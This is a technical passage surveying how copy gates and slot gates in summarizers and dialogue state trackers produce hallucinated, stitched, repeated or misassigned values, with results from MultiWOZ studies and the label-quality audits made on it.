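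*TripPy* (Heck, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2020), which presents a system for tracking what a user has asked for in a dialogue, lists omitted and repeated words as typical errors of trackers that generate their values. *BioCopy* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues) reports that copying one word at a time loses essential tokens in long spans.

Span extraction can still get the length wrong. Singh and colleagues list, among other errors, spans that have the correct label but are too short or too long. TripPy chooses the start and end of a span separately, without checking their order, so the value is empty if the end comes before the start. The relation extractor CopyRE cuts names short by design, because it points only to the last word of each name. *CopyMTL* (Zeng, Zhang and Liu, 2019) shows it returning "Jobs" for "Steven Jobs" and "Francisco" for "San Francisco".

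Repetition is possible because the basic copy formula keeps no record of what the model has already copied. See and colleagues added one, called coverage. For each source position $i$, the coverage $c_i$ is the total attention it has received so far, and training adds a penalty for attending to it again:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_i \min(a_i, c_i)$$

If "Curry" gets 0.85 of the attention at the first step and 0.60 at the second, the second step adds 0.60 to the penalty. Attending to a new word instead adds nothing. After 3,000 more training steps, the penalty had fallen from about 0.5 to 0.2, and most of the repetition was gone.

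However, coverage made hallucinations more severe when Wilber and colleagues used it in a model trained on XSum, a collection of one-sentence BBC summaries. It may also work less well for extraction than for summarization. For example, a user who wants a taxi to the restaurant needs "Curry Garden" in two slots, and if the model fills both in one output, coverage penalizes the second copy.

### When a hard gate picks the wrong branch

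A hard gate either blocks all outside words at a step or places no limit on them. In the missing-time example, a hard gate that puts copying at 0.83 would copy, so the model could not output "18:00" and would again have to copy something, such as "four".

The soft gate does better when the source has the answer but the gate wrongly favors generating. Suppose again that "Curry" has 0.85 of the attention and a vocabulary probability of 0.02, while "Golden" has the highest vocabulary probability, 0.30. If the gate sets the probability of generating, $p_{\text{gen}}$, to 0.6, a hard gate writes "Golden". A soft gate gives "Curry" 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.352 and "Golden" only 0.18. With the soft gate, "Curry" stays more probable until $p_{\text{gen}}$ reaches 0.75, whereas the hard gate switches to "Golden" at 0.5.

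A hard gate can also select between several ways of copying. In TripPy, one branch copies a span from what the user said and another reuses the value of a different slot. The request "a taxi to the restaurant" needs the second branch. If the gate selects the first, the system searches for the destination in the user's words, where the restaurant's name may not appear.

### Why misassigned values survive every design

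Restricting the output to text from the source limits which values a model can return, but not which slots it can put them in. If "Curry Garden" appears in the source, the model can return it as the restaurant name or as the taxi destination, and the choice depends entirely on the scores.

CopyRE shows how badly those scores can fail. It extracts facts with two names in a fixed order, such as a person and a birthplace. Its score for copying source position $i$ at step $t$ is a sum of two parts, one from the decoder's state $s_t$ and one from the source vector $h_i$. Zeng and colleagues prove that the first part cancels:

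$$\frac{\exp(s_t W_1 + h_i W_2)}{\sum_j \exp(s_t W_1 + h_j W_2)} = \frac{\exp(h_i W_2)}{\sum_j \exp(h_j W_2)}$$

The right-hand side does not contain $t$, so the model ranks the words the same way when it extracts the person as when it extracts the birthplace. A rule stops it from choosing the same word twice, so it outputs the highest-ranked word as the first of the two names and the second-ranked word as the other, in nearly random order. On a scale from 0 to 1, its F1 was 0.84 for the type of relation but only 0.64 for the names.

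In a booking system with this flaw, the scores for "Curry Garden" and "Garden House" would not depend on which slot the model was filling. Passing the two parts through a non-linear function together, as the pointer network does with tanh, fixes this because they no longer separate. With that change and a component that recovers full names, F1 for complete facts from *New York Times* articles rose from 0.587 to 0.720.

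Better scores make misassignment rarer but don't rule it out. Singh and colleagues' span copier seldom invented a span, but it sometimes gave a correct one the wrong label, as when it marked "Coke" as a name instead of a company. An example featured in See and colleagues' paper has a similar error. In the article, Nigeria's new president promises to fight corruption and to curb violence in the northeast. In the pointer-generator's summary, he fights corruption "in the northeast part of nigeria". The article does mention the northeast, but as the location of the violence. See and colleagues describe this summary as accurate.

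The table shows which errors each design allows when each token is a whole word and the span copier returns one span per value.

| Error | Soft gate | Hard gate | Pointing word by word | Copying one span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word from outside the source | Yes, up to $p_{\text{gen}}$ per step | Yes, if the gate picks generating | No | No |
| Stitched value | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repeated word | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
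| Value cut short | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misassigned value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How small risks add up over a value

A value is correct only if every word in it is correct. If each word goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, a value of $k$ words goes wrong with probability

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k$$

If each word has a 2% risk of being wrong, the risk of an error is 4% for a two-word value and almost 10% for a five-word value. Splitting words into pieces adds more chances for error. Yan and colleagues mention the protein name "lipoxygenase isoforms", which their tokenizer splits into six pieces. At a 2% risk per piece, the name would be wrong 11% of the time.

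Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, the risk for the whole value lies between the risk of its worst piece and the sum of the risks of all its pieces. For the protein name, that is between 2% and 12%.

The limit on outside words also weakens as values get longer. If $p_{\text{gen}}$ stays at 0.17 and the model samples its words, the chance of at least one outside word can be as high as 17% for a one-word value and 61% for a five-word value.

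Yan and colleagues' results suggest that output length matters only a little. They trained their model to write the same names in three ways, which took an average of 2.44, 3.0 and 3.55 output steps in one news dataset. The shortest form had the best F1, 93.24, but the longest scored 92.96, slightly higher than the middle one's 92.88. They think the longest form benefited from its similarity to the text the model was first trained on.

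### What the formula cannot tell

The formula allows words from outside the source, with a total probability of at most $p_{\text{gen}}$. How often they appear also depends on how much of the vocabulary distribution falls outside the source, which can only be determined by measurement.

Wilber and colleagues tested this by forcing the gate open in See and colleagues' trained model. They set a minimum $p_{\min}$ and replaced the gate's value with

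$$p^*_{\text{gen}} = p_{\min} + (1 - p_{\min})\, p_{\text{gen}}$$

One article was about the footballer Raheem Sterling, aged 20, who had scored six goals that season. With a minimum of 0.5, which turns a typical 0.17 into 0.585, the summary still had the correct number of goals. At 0.75, it gave him six goals in one sentence and three in the next. At 1, with no copying, it gave his age as 19 and his goals as four, then three.

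The details stayed correct for so long because the vocabulary distribution often gives high probability to the word the copy layer would have copied. In that case a high $p_{\text{gen}}$ does no harm, and the upper limit greatly overstates the risk. The experiment covers only a handful of articles, but it changes only the gate, so the wrong ages and goals must come from the loss of copying.

The average $p_{\text{gen}}$ in this model was 0.204, and it was even lower for names and numbers. When the same design was trained on XSum, the average was 0.828, so the limit excludes very little there. In one XSum summary, firefighters "are continuing to search for a man" after a rollercoaster crash, although the article describes the rescue in the past tense.

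## How does a slot gate decide whether a value was given, and how often is it wrong?

A slot gate is a classifier that decides whether the source gives any value for a slot. If it decides there is none, the slot is left empty. Most measurements of slot gates come from dialogue state tracking, which means keeping a running list of what a user wants. After each user turn, the tracker outputs a value or "none" for every slot, and the booking system uses this list to search its database.

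Researchers usually test trackers on MultiWOZ, a collection of roughly 10,000 conversations about restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis and tourist attractions, with 30 slots to track. Most of these slots are empty at any given turn. In *Efficient Dialogue State Tracking by Selectively Overwriting Memory*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2019) found that a tracker that writes out only the filled slots wrote an average of 5.7 per turn. The main score is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns in which every slot is correct, so one value in a slot that should be empty lowers the score as much as getting all 30 slots wrong.

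### TRADE: write a value, then keep or discard it

Wu, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Multi-Domain State Generator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, presented TRADE, a tracker that combines the pointer-generator's soft copy gate with a slot gate. At every turn, TRADE generates a value for each of the 30 slots, whether or not the user has given one. The slot gate decides which values to keep.

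For each slot, the decoder starts from a vector that stands for the slot, the sum of one vector for the topic ("restaurant") and one for the field ("time"). From there, it attends to the recent dialogue and writes the value as the pointer-generator does. The slot gate uses the context vector $c$ from the decoder's first step:

$$G = \text{softmax}(W_g\, c)$$

$W_g$ is a learned matrix, and $G$ holds the probabilities of three classes, ptr, none and dontcare. "Ptr" means TRADE keeps the decoder's value, even if the decoder generated it instead of copying it. "Dontcare" means the user has no preference.

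In the request for a table at the Curry Garden, the user gives no booking time, but the decoder still writes one, say "18:00". If the gate gives "none" the highest probability, TRADE discards the time and leaves the slot empty. If "ptr" has the highest probability, TRADE fills the slot with "18:00". The gate can't reject a value for being absent from the source, because its input $c$ is computed before the decoder writes its first word.

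Training adds the gate's loss to the decoder's with equal weight, so the gate needs a label for every slot at every turn. Wu and colleagues let the decoder generate words from a vocabulary as well as copy them, because a user may ask for somewhere "economical" or "inexpensive" when the labelled value is "cheap".

TRADE reached a joint goal accuracy of 48.62% and got 96.92% of individual slots right. If errors in different slots were independent, only 39% of turns would have no mistakes, so the errors must cluster in the same turns. Error rates by slot ranged from 1.33% for a taxi's arrival time to 8.50% for restaurant names. These figures count any wrong entry, including omissions, so they don't show how many values were hallucinated.

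### TripPy: a gate that also chooses where to copy from

TripPy, the tracker by Heck and colleagues, has no vocabulary to generate values from. Its slot gate chooses among five classes, three of which are ways of copying:

| Class | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| none | The turn gives no value for the slot | No booking time in the request |
| dontcare | The user has no preference | "Any price is fine" |
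| span | The user states the value | "a table at the Curry Garden" |
| inform | The system offered the value and the user accepts it | "Yes, book that one" |
| refer | Another slot already holds the value | "a taxi to the restaurant" |

If the gate outputs "inform", the tracker copies the value from a memory of what the system has just offered. If it outputs "refer", another classifier chooses the slot to copy from. For yes-or-no slots such as hotel parking, the gate has "true" and "false" in place of the three copying classes.

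BERT, a pretrained language encoder, summarizes the current turn and the earlier dialogue in a single vector, which is the gate's main input. The gate accounts for 80% of the weight in the training loss, and finding spans and resolving references account for 10% each.

In TripPy, "none" means that the current turn adds nothing, so the slot keeps its earlier value. A wrong entry therefore stays until a later value overwrites it. TRADE instead uses "none" to mean that the slot is empty, and predicts this afresh at every turn.

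With span extraction alone, the model's joint goal accuracy was 42.63% on MultiWOZ 2.1, a corrected version of the data. The two other ways of copying raised it to 49.23%, and adding the earlier dialogue raised it to 52.58%. The full system reached 55.29%. Heck and colleagues attribute much of the gain from the earlier dialogue to the slot gate, which detected the presence and type of a value more accurately.

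They also replaced most values in the test conversations with invented ones, so that about 84% of the distinct slot-value pairs had never appeared in training. Several slots about trains got worse, but most slots kept their accuracy, so finding the words of an unfamiliar value was evidently not the main difficulty.

### When the gate is wrong

A slot gate can close when a value was given, which leaves the slot empty, or open when none was given. The first error may lead the system to ask again or search too broadly. The second is often worse, because the next component then has to supply a value. In TRADE this is a likely value, such as "18:00", and in TripPy it is usually some of the user's own words, such as "four".

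Even a low rate of false openings matters because so many slots are empty. Suppose a gate wrongly opens on 1% of empty slots, independently of one another. In a turn with 30 empty slots, the chance of at least one invented entry is

$$1 - 0.99^{30} = 0.26$$

With about six slots filled and 24 empty, it is still 21%.

A developer can reduce false openings by requiring more certainty before the gate opens. Let $p$ be the probability that the user gave a value. Filling the slot risks a wrong entry with probability $1-p$, and leaving it empty risks an omission with probability $p$. If the two errors cost $C_{\text{entry}}$ and $C_{\text{omission}}$, the gate should open only when

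$$p > \frac{C_{\text{entry}}}{C_{\text{entry}} + C_{\text{omission}}}$$

If a wrong booking is four times as bad as an unnecessary question, the gate should fill a slot only when the probability that the user gave a value is above 0.8. Joint goal accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, so a gate tuned for that score will fill slots at lower probabilities than it should in a booking system.

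Gao, Sethi and colleagues (2019), in *Dialog State Tracking*, counted both errors in a tracker that extracts spans. Its main gate decides whether a slot changes or carries over its content from the previous turn. If the slot changes, a classifier chooses between "yes", "no", "don't care" and a span, and another model finds the span if there is one. The errors on the development set broke down as follows:

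| Error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Empty slot given a value | 42.4% |
| Real value predicted as none | 23.1% |
| Wrong candidate, such as "4" people instead of "8" | 19.1% |
| Different form from the label, such as "3:30" for "15:30" | 12.9% |
| Wrong boundary, such as "nandos city centre" for "nandos" | 2.5% |

The top two rows are exact counts, and the rest are estimates from a sample of 200 errors. The two gate errors together make up 65.5% of the total, and false openings are nearly twice as common as omissions.

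However, the 42.4% is not a rate of hallucinated values, because this tracker can only return text from the dialogue, apart from "yes", "no" and "don't care". Most of its false entries must therefore be misassigned values. Some of the entries counted as false may be correct, because the MultiWOZ labels sometimes record a value several turns late.

Mistakes also accumulate because the tracker carries old entries forward. At the first turn, 23.9% of turns had at least one error, rising to 71.5% at the fifth and 94.8% at the tenth.

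### What a perfect gate would fix

To find out which component caused the errors, Gao and colleagues replaced each component's output in turn with the correct answers. Kim and colleagues did the same with their tracker, SOM-DST. Its gate chooses one of four operations for each slot: keep the old content, delete it, set it to "dontcare" or update it. The decoder, which has a soft copy gate like TRADE's, writes values only for the slots marked "update", an average of 1.14 per turn compared with 30 for TRADE.

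The table gives the joint goal accuracy in each test. For the tracker by Gao and colleagues, "gate" means the carryover decision.

| Component replaced by correct answers | Gao and colleagues, MultiWOZ 2.0 | Kim and colleagues, MultiWOZ 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.10% | 53.01% |
| Value extractor or generator | 45.77% | 56.37% |
| Gate | 60.18% | 89.85% |
| All components | 73.12% | 100% |

A perfect gate would correct 78% of the turns that SOM-DST gets wrong, whereas a perfect value generator would correct only 7%. A perfect gate would help the tracker by Gao and colleagues less, because some correct values never appear in the dialogue. That tracker's accuracy would reach only 73.12% even if every component were perfect, though the gate would still provide 60% of the possible gain.

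Part of this benefit comes from preventing old mistakes from accumulating. Kim and colleagues removed that effect by giving the model the correct list from the previous turn. Accuracy was then 81.00% with the model's own gate and 96.27% with a perfect one, so the gate still caused about 80% of the wrong turns.

These tests measure more than the decision about whether a value exists, because a perfect gate also identifies the slot the value belongs to. If it marks only the taxi destination for an update, the model cannot put "Garden House" in the hotel slot by mistake. The gains therefore come from correcting omissions and misassigned values as well as hallucinated ones, and neither paper separates the three.

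SOM-DST's gating task is hard partly because slots rarely change. In the test set, 96% of the correct decisions are "carry over", so a gate that always chose it would be right 96% of the time. The actual gate had an F1 of 98.66 for carrying over, 80.10 for updating, 32.51 for "dontcare" and 2.86 for deleting. It almost never cleared a slot correctly when the user dropped a request, but the test set contains only 109 such cases.

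Changing the encoder may not be enough to fix the gate. Gao and colleagues tried four ways of encoding the dialogue, and the per-turn accuracy of the carryover decisions stayed between 74.75% and 75.98%.

### Language models without a slot gate

A large language model can write the whole list of slots and values as text, without a separate slot gate. It leaves a slot empty by not writing the slot's name, and if it writes the name, a value normally follows.

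*ChatGPT for Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking* (Heck, Lubis and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version of ChatGPT with instructions but no examples. ChatGPT reached a joint goal accuracy of 31.5% on MultiWOZ 2.1, while the best trackers trained for the task reached nearly 60%. It was better than TripPy at picking up values users stated directly, but it missed about 28% of the values the system had offered and the user had accepted.

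ChatGPT also used "dontcare" too freely. When a user asked for a taxi from a Pizza Hut after 04:30, it recorded that the user had no preference about the hotel's name or the type of attraction, neither of which had come up. About 35% of the cases in which it filled an empty slot were of this kind, compared with 5% for TripPy. A "dontcare" that the user never expressed is also a hallucinated value. The paper's figures for "hallucinated slots" count slot names that were not on the list, rather than hallucinated values. For example, 8.6% of the slots ChatGPT predicted were for information the user had requested, such as a hotel's address.

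Trackers with slot gates remain competitive with some later, larger models. *Know Your Mistakes* (Dey, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares trackers on MultiWOZ 2.4, which has cleaner labels. GPT-4o scored 36.10% without examples, and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, scored 64.34% after training on the task. TripPy and SOM-DST, which are far smaller and several years older, scored 64.75% and 66.78%. *GEM* (2026), which combines a language model with two specialized networks, reports 65.19% on MultiWOZ 2.2, but scores on different versions are not directly comparable.

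*Improving Dialogue State Tracking through Combinatorial Search for In-Context Examples* (Pyun, Park and Jo, 2025) divides language models' errors into misses and hallucinations. A miss is a slot-value pair in the correct list that the prediction lacks, and a hallucination is a predicted pair that is not in the correct list. By this definition, any wrong entry is a hallucination, including a misassigned value or an incorrect change to an earlier entry.

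Without examples in the prompt, hallucinations were generally more common than misses. With ten examples, misses were more common in three of the four systems, all but GPT-3.5 Turbo. Examples evidently make the models less likely to fill slots. In a separate test with only three examples, the model first marked every slot of a topic "dontcare" and corrected them in later turns.

Many of the wrong entries came from what the system said. If the system says a hotel is in the north, the model may record "north" as the user's preference. In the terms used here, that value is misassigned, not hallucinated. The values the model missed were often names that the system had suggested and the user had confirmed. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other, because the model has to record what the user accepts but ignore what the system only mentions.

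A second user makes the decision even harder. *Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (2025) describes cases in which a model correctly recorded "Warkworth House" as the hotel but missed the name once a second user's remarks were added. In other cases, the added remarks led the model to fill the wrong slot.

### Adding a slot gate to a language model

Dey and colleagues added a slot gate, which they call an accountability head, to three language models. It takes the model's vector $\phi$ for the last token of the dialogue and computes a separate probability for each slot:

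$$p = \sigma(W\phi + b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are learned parameters. The model learns to predict these probabilities while it learns to write the list. After the model writes the list, a correction step deletes any slot with a probability below 0.1 and adds any missing slot with a probability of at least 0.5. To fill an added slot, the program appends the slot's name to the list and lets the model continue.

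The table shows the results on MultiWOZ 2.4. Each cell gives the figure for the plain model, then with the gate, then after correction.

| Model | Joint goal accuracy (%) | Turns with a false entry (%) | Turns with an omission (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 64.34, 67.13, 70.51 | 12.17, 13.17, 12.83 | 23.72, 18.28, 14.44 |
| Mistral | 65.86, 68.58, 69.84 | 11.90, 11.35, 12.74 | 20.41, 16.94, 14.19 |
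| Gemma | 62.12, 65.05, 66.27 | 6.35, 12.47, 16.08 | 28.84, 20.15, 15.08 |

The gate improved accuracy by preventing omissions rather than false entries (any values in slots that should be empty). In Gemma, the share of turns with a false entry more than doubled.

This happens because Dey and colleagues set the thresholds to maximize joint goal accuracy. In one test with Llama, they only deleted slots and raised the deletion threshold to 0.3. False entries fell from 13.17% to 8.24% of turns, while omissions rose from 18.28% to 22.86%. Joint goal accuracy barely changed, from 67.13% to 67.24%, but a booking system would probably be better off with the higher threshold.

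Some false entries are hallucinated. One user asked for a moderately priced place to stay, and the model also recorded "expensive" as the price range for a restaurant the user had never mentioned. The gate gave that slot a probability of 0.02, so the correction step removed the value. Other false entries are values from the dialogue. When a user wanted a later train than the one the system had offered, the correction step added "cambridge" as the departure station because the system had described a train from there, but the labels leave that slot empty.

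Hallucinated values in empty slots therefore affect at most about 12% of turns for the plain Llama model. If each turn has 24 empty slots and errors are independent, this would correspond to a false opening on about 0.5% of empty slots, half the rate in the earlier calculation. The 12% figure also counts a false entry again at every turn it stays on the list, so there are fewer separate mistakes. It doesn't cover hallucinated values in slots that should hold a different value, but Dey and colleagues say that models of this kind usually get the value right once they have the right slot.

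The system can also ask the user about doubtful slots instead of correcting them automatically. Llama reached a joint goal accuracy of 70.78% this way, compared with 70.49% with automatic correction, in a test where another language model, GPT-4o mini, played the user. Real users might answer less reliably, and each question lengthens the conversation.

A gate can also check a value against the text before accepting it. In *AVERT*, Lee and Pfister (2026) correct a tracker for spoken conversations. Their system fills an empty slot only if a candidate value scores high enough and its first word appears in the transcript. They check only the first word because speech recognition often garbles part of a name. As a result, a stitched value such as "Curry House" would still pass this check. The complete system, which also checks values against the recording, raised joint goal accuracy from 38.34%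 to 40.13%.

Even without an added gate, a language model's internal vectors contain much of the information a gate needs. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied eight models that write database queries directly from a conversation. They trained linear classifiers on the models' vectors from just before each query. The classifiers identified which slots the user had constrained with an F1 of 0.75 to 0.81, but identified the exact values only 18% to 31% of the time. When the researchers supplied the slot's name, accuracy on values rose to between 62% and 94%. The models seem to determine which slots matter before they retrieve the values, much as a tracker with a slot gate does.

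Qwen, a 7-billion-parameter model, left 687 constraints that users had given out of its queries. In 230 of these cases, the classifier found no sign that the slot was active. In 197, the slot was active and the model did not favour a wrong value when given the slot's name, but it still omitted the constraint. In another 38, the model preferred a wrong value, and the remaining 222 were unclear.

Dokme and Heck then used the classifier as a slot gate that edits the model's query. Across five models, the share of queries that were exactly right rose from 31.8% to 62.1%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 27.2% to 37.1%. An exact query has no missing or wrong constraints, so this gain, too, includes fixes to errors other than hallucinated values. The models had from 7 billion to about 70 billion parameters, and the strongest models of 2026 may need less correction.

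## What do training data teach a gate to do?

If the training references contain values that the source lacks, training opens the copy gate and makes such values more probable. The reason lies in the pointer-generator's loss. For a reference word $w^*$ that the source lacks, only the vocabulary's part of the mixture counts:

$$-\log P(w^*) = -\log p_{\text{gen}} - \log P_{\text{vocab}}(w^*)$$

Suppose a crowd worker labelled the request for a table at the Curry Garden with a booking time of 18:00, although the user gave no time. If $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.17 and the vocabulary gives "18:00" a probability of 0.01, the loss is 1.77 + 4.61 = 6.38. Better copying can't reduce the loss. Opening the gate to 0.9 reduces it to 4.71, and also raising the vocabulary probability to 0.5 reduces it to 0.80. Training therefore opens the gate and makes "18:00" a more likely guess.

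How far the gate opens depends on what it can detect. Suppose a share $q$ of the reference times are missing from their sources, while the copy layer finds all the others with certainty and the vocabulary never proposes them. If the gate can't tell the two cases apart, its average loss is

$$-q \log p_{\text{gen}} - (1-q)\log(1-p_{\text{gen}})$$

which is lowest when $p_{\text{gen}} = q$. With 10% unsupported times, the gate would settle at 0.10. But a gate that can detect from the context vector that the source contains no time will do better on this loss by opening almost fully in those cases and closing in the rest. It then opens exactly where the user gave no value.

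A normalized value, such as a label of "18:00" for "6 pm", opens the gate in the same way. This helps the model learn the necessary conversion, but it also teaches the gate to open for times in general.

A span extractor can't write "18:00" here, but unsupported labels can still train its slot gate to open.

### Labels that nobody mentioned

MultiWOZ, the usual test for dialogue trackers, contained thousands of unsupported labels. Two crowd workers produced each conversation, one playing the user and the other the booking system. After each user turn, the second worker typed in what the user wanted, and the tool then displayed the matching restaurants or hotels. Zang, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *MultiWOZ 2.2*, audited the labels of version 2.1 and found hallucinated values in 3,128 turns across 948 conversations. That is about 4% of user turns and 9% of conversations. They distinguished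 four types:

| Type | What the user wanted | Label in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Early markup | Moderately priced British food | Restaurant "one seven", which the system suggested only in its next reply |
| Taken from the database | The address of the hospital | Department "acute medical assessment unit", which nobody mentioned |
| Typing error | A table on Thursday at 5:00 | 15:00 |
| Implicit time processing | A taxi that arrives by the time of an 11:00 booking | Arrival by 10:45 |

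A tracker that learns from the 10:45 example has to subtract 15 minutes from some bookings but not others, even though 10:45 is a sensible guess by someone who wants to be early for dinner. In another conversation, the worker rounded a train's arrival time from 12:08 to 12:15.

Zang and colleagues corrected these labels, along with many others that were merely inconsistent, and tested three trackers on the old and new versions. Joint goal accuracy barely changed, going from 46.0% to 45.4% for TRADE, from 43.4% to 42.0% for a second tracker and from 51.2% to 51.7% for a third.

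This is weak evidence about the incentive to invent values. Most of the corrections only listed alternative ways of writing a correct value, and the corrections changed the test labels as well as the training labels. Joint goal accuracy also combines hallucinated values with all other errors. A fairer test would train one model on each version of the data and count the hallucinated values on the same clean test set.

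Missing labels had a larger measured effect. Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, compared two conversations in which the system suggests All Saints Church and the user asks for more details. One worker recorded the church's name as the user's choice and the other didn't. When near-identical conversations have contradictory labels, a slot gate can at best learn how often workers recorded the name.

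Qian and colleagues added the missing labels, which changed more than 70% of the conversations. TRADE's joint goal accuracy rose from 45.6% to 55.2%, and that of a tracker based on BART, a pretrained encoder-decoder, rose from 56.0% to 67.4%. Part of the gain comes from scoring, since some predictions previously counted as false entries now matched the labels. The new version still has flaws. For example, one conversation has a label for a Monday hotel booking but never mentions Monday.

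### Cambridge by default

Labels can also encourage a model to invent values when they are all correct. Cambridge is the destination in about 50% of the train conversations, although there are 13 possible destinations. Qian and colleagues show the effect on SimpleTOD, a tracker built on the language model GPT-2. When a user asked for a train on Wednesday, the tracker recorded the day correctly but added Cambridge as the destination, which the conversation had never mentioned.

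The ordinary test set rarely exposes such habits, because the same values are common in it. Li, Yavuz and colleagues (2020) calculated in *CoCo* that 98.4% of the hotel names in the test set and 99.4% of the train destinations also appear in the training data. A tracker can therefore score well by recognizing familiar names, even if it has not learned to find a name from the words around it.

### Random strings in place of names

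Song, Zang and colleagues (2020), in *Data Augmentation for Copy-Mechanism in Dialogue State Tracking*, separated the two abilities by replacing each value with a random string of ten letters and spaces and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. A user might ask, for example, for a restaurant that serves "qhz vkwopa" food. A tracker that relied on phrases like "a restaurant that serves" should have done about as well as before.

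The tracker they tested is a span extractor with a slot gate. Song and colleagues trained the tracker on either the original values or random strings and tested each version on both. The random strings in training and testing came from the same set, so those values were also familiar to the model trained on them. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training values | Test values | WoZ 2.0 | DSTC2 | MultiWOZ |
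|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.924 | 0.985 | 0.908 |
| Original | Random | 0.580 | 0.323 | 0.441 |
| Random | Random | 0.959 | 0.986 | 0.884 |
| Random | Original | 0.528 | 0.239 | 0.363 |

The test used ten slots from MultiWOZ, mostly names and places. It used only the food slot from WoZ 2.0 and DSTC2, which are smaller collections of restaurant conversations.

The third row rules out the simplest objection, that random strings are hard to extract. The tracker handled them well once it had seen them in training, and it then failed on real foods and hotels. Its performance depended on whether the values were familiar. Song and colleagues conclude that the model memorizes values instead of inferring them from context.

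That conclusion needs two qualifications. The tracker started from random word vectors, so it presumably had no useful vector for a string that never occurred in training. A pretrained model has learned vectors for far more words and can often represent an unfamiliar word by its pieces. Also, F1 doesn't distinguish between the slot gate closing on an unfamiliar value and the pointers missing it.

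The experiment also doesn't measure hallucination directly, because a span extractor can only return words from the conversation. In a model that generates words from a vocabulary, the same reliance on familiar values can produce hallucinated ones. When Qian and colleagues replaced the names in the MultiWOZ test set with names from another dataset, the BART tracker's joint goal accuracy fell from 56.0% to 27.0%. In one conversation, the user accepted the hotel Kings Cross, but the tracker recorded "a and b guest house", which appears nowhere in the conversation.

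Song and colleagues found that more varied values help. They made extra copies of the training sentences and replaced values with new random strings half of the time. With 64 copies for WoZ 2.0 and 32 for the other two collections, the results were as follows:

| Dataset | Familiar values, before and after | Unfamiliar values, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| WoZ 2.0 | 0.924, 0.907 | 0.580, 0.882 |
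| DSTC2 | 0.985, 0.971 | 0.323, 0.959 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.908, 0.903 | 0.441, 0.885 |

The unfamiliar test values were also random strings, so the tracker could have learned what random strings look like. But in a separate test with only random strings in the training data, F1 on the real values still rose with the number of different strings. When one sentence frame appears with dozens of different values, memorizing any of them helps little, and the frame becomes the better clue.

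### Invented names that TripPy did find

Most of TripPy's slots kept their accuracy when Heck and colleagues replaced most of the test values with invented ones. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the tests differ in ways that favour TripPy. It builds on BERT, which was trained on a large amount of text before any booking dialogue, and an invented hotel name still looks like a hotel name. Heck and colleagues also note that many of the unseen values in the original test data are times of day, whose fixed format makes them easy to spot.

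The measured size of a loss also depends on the choice of score. Accuracy per slot normally includes the turns in which the slot is rightly left empty. If a slot is filled in 20% of turns, and the tracker's success on those turns falls from 95% to 75%, the slot's accuracy drops by only four points. But if six slots are filled and success on each falls by the same amount, the chance of getting all six right falls from 74% to 18%, assuming errors are independent.

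Joint goal accuracy fell when Li and colleagues tested TripPy, TRADE and SimpleTOD on new values. Unfamiliar values from within MultiWOZ lowered it by up to 11.8 points, and values from outside MultiWOZ, such as hotel names from Wikipedia, lowered it by about 10 more. The drops were similar for all three trackers, so TripPy's copying gave it no clear advantage here. Rewording what the user said without changing the values lowered accuracy by at most 2 points.

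Their hardest test also combined slots that users rarely mention together, such as the type of food and the number of people. TripPy's joint goal accuracy, under this study's scoring rules, fell from 61.3% on the original test set to 35.5% on this one. After further training on generated conversations with other new values, it recovered to 56.2%, and its score on the original test set rose slightly, to 62.6%. A copying tracker can evidently learn to handle new names, but training on MultiWOZ alone doesn't make it do so reliably.

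The design of the copy layer may also affect how much a model memorizes. Balaraman and Magnini (2019), in *A Robust Data-Driven Approach for Dialogue State Tracking of Unseen Slot Values*, removed 26 of 74 foods from the DSTC2 training data. An earlier pointer network did worse on the missing foods than on the rest, while their own model did about equally well on both. But their model has an easier task, because it scores a supplied list of candidate foods that includes the missing ones.

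### Why the gate copies more in use than in training

In summarization, the gate's behaviour in training is a poor guide to its behaviour in use. See and colleagues report that $p_{\text{gen}}$ averaged about 0.30 early in training and about 0.53 by the end, but only 0.17 when the trained model wrote summaries.

Their explanation is that the reference summary guides the decoder word by word only in training. A human summary repeatedly departs from the article's wording, and each departure gives the decoder a context in which generating is the better choice. The model's own summary mostly follows the article. Once the model has copied a few words in a row, the article's next word is an easy continuation, so the model probably keeps copying.

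*May the Force Be with Your Copy Mechanism* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 17% of the reference words in this news collection do not appear in the article. These words are too few to account for the 0.53 on their own, so the gate must also open for many words that the model could have copied, such as "the", which it predicts well from its vocabulary.

The shift towards copying happens to help with values, but it isn't dependable. In the model trained on XSum, the gate stayed mostly open during use.

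### Switching the pointer off during training

Many researchers considered 0.17 too low because they wanted summaries in new words. Boutkan, Rau and colleagues (2019), in *Point-less*, suspected that the model learns to copy early on and never trains its generator properly. They tried pointer dropout, which sets $p_{\text{gen}}$ to 1 for a randomly chosen 20% of training summaries, so the model has to generate every word of them.

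Boutkan and colleagues expected dropout to reduce copying, but the gate barely changed in use. The average $p_{\text{gen}}$, the probability of generating a word rather than copying it, rose from 0.54 to 0.67 in training but went from 0.18 to 0.17 in use. The share of four-word sequences that did not appear in the article fell from 12.8% to 11.5%, while ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the reference, rose from 38.14 to 38.35. Boutkan and colleagues suggest that dropout gives the generator more practice without penalizing the model for copying.

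Penalizing copying did raise $p_{\text{gen}}$ in use, to 0.32 with a flat penalty and to 0.36 with a penalty aimed at copying common words, but ROUGE-1 fell to 37.63 and 36.48 respectively. The second penalty is more relevant to extraction because it should leave rare names to the copy layer. In one sample summary, the gate still favoured copying for "Ellie Meredith" and "Down Syndrome" while the model generated most of the other words.

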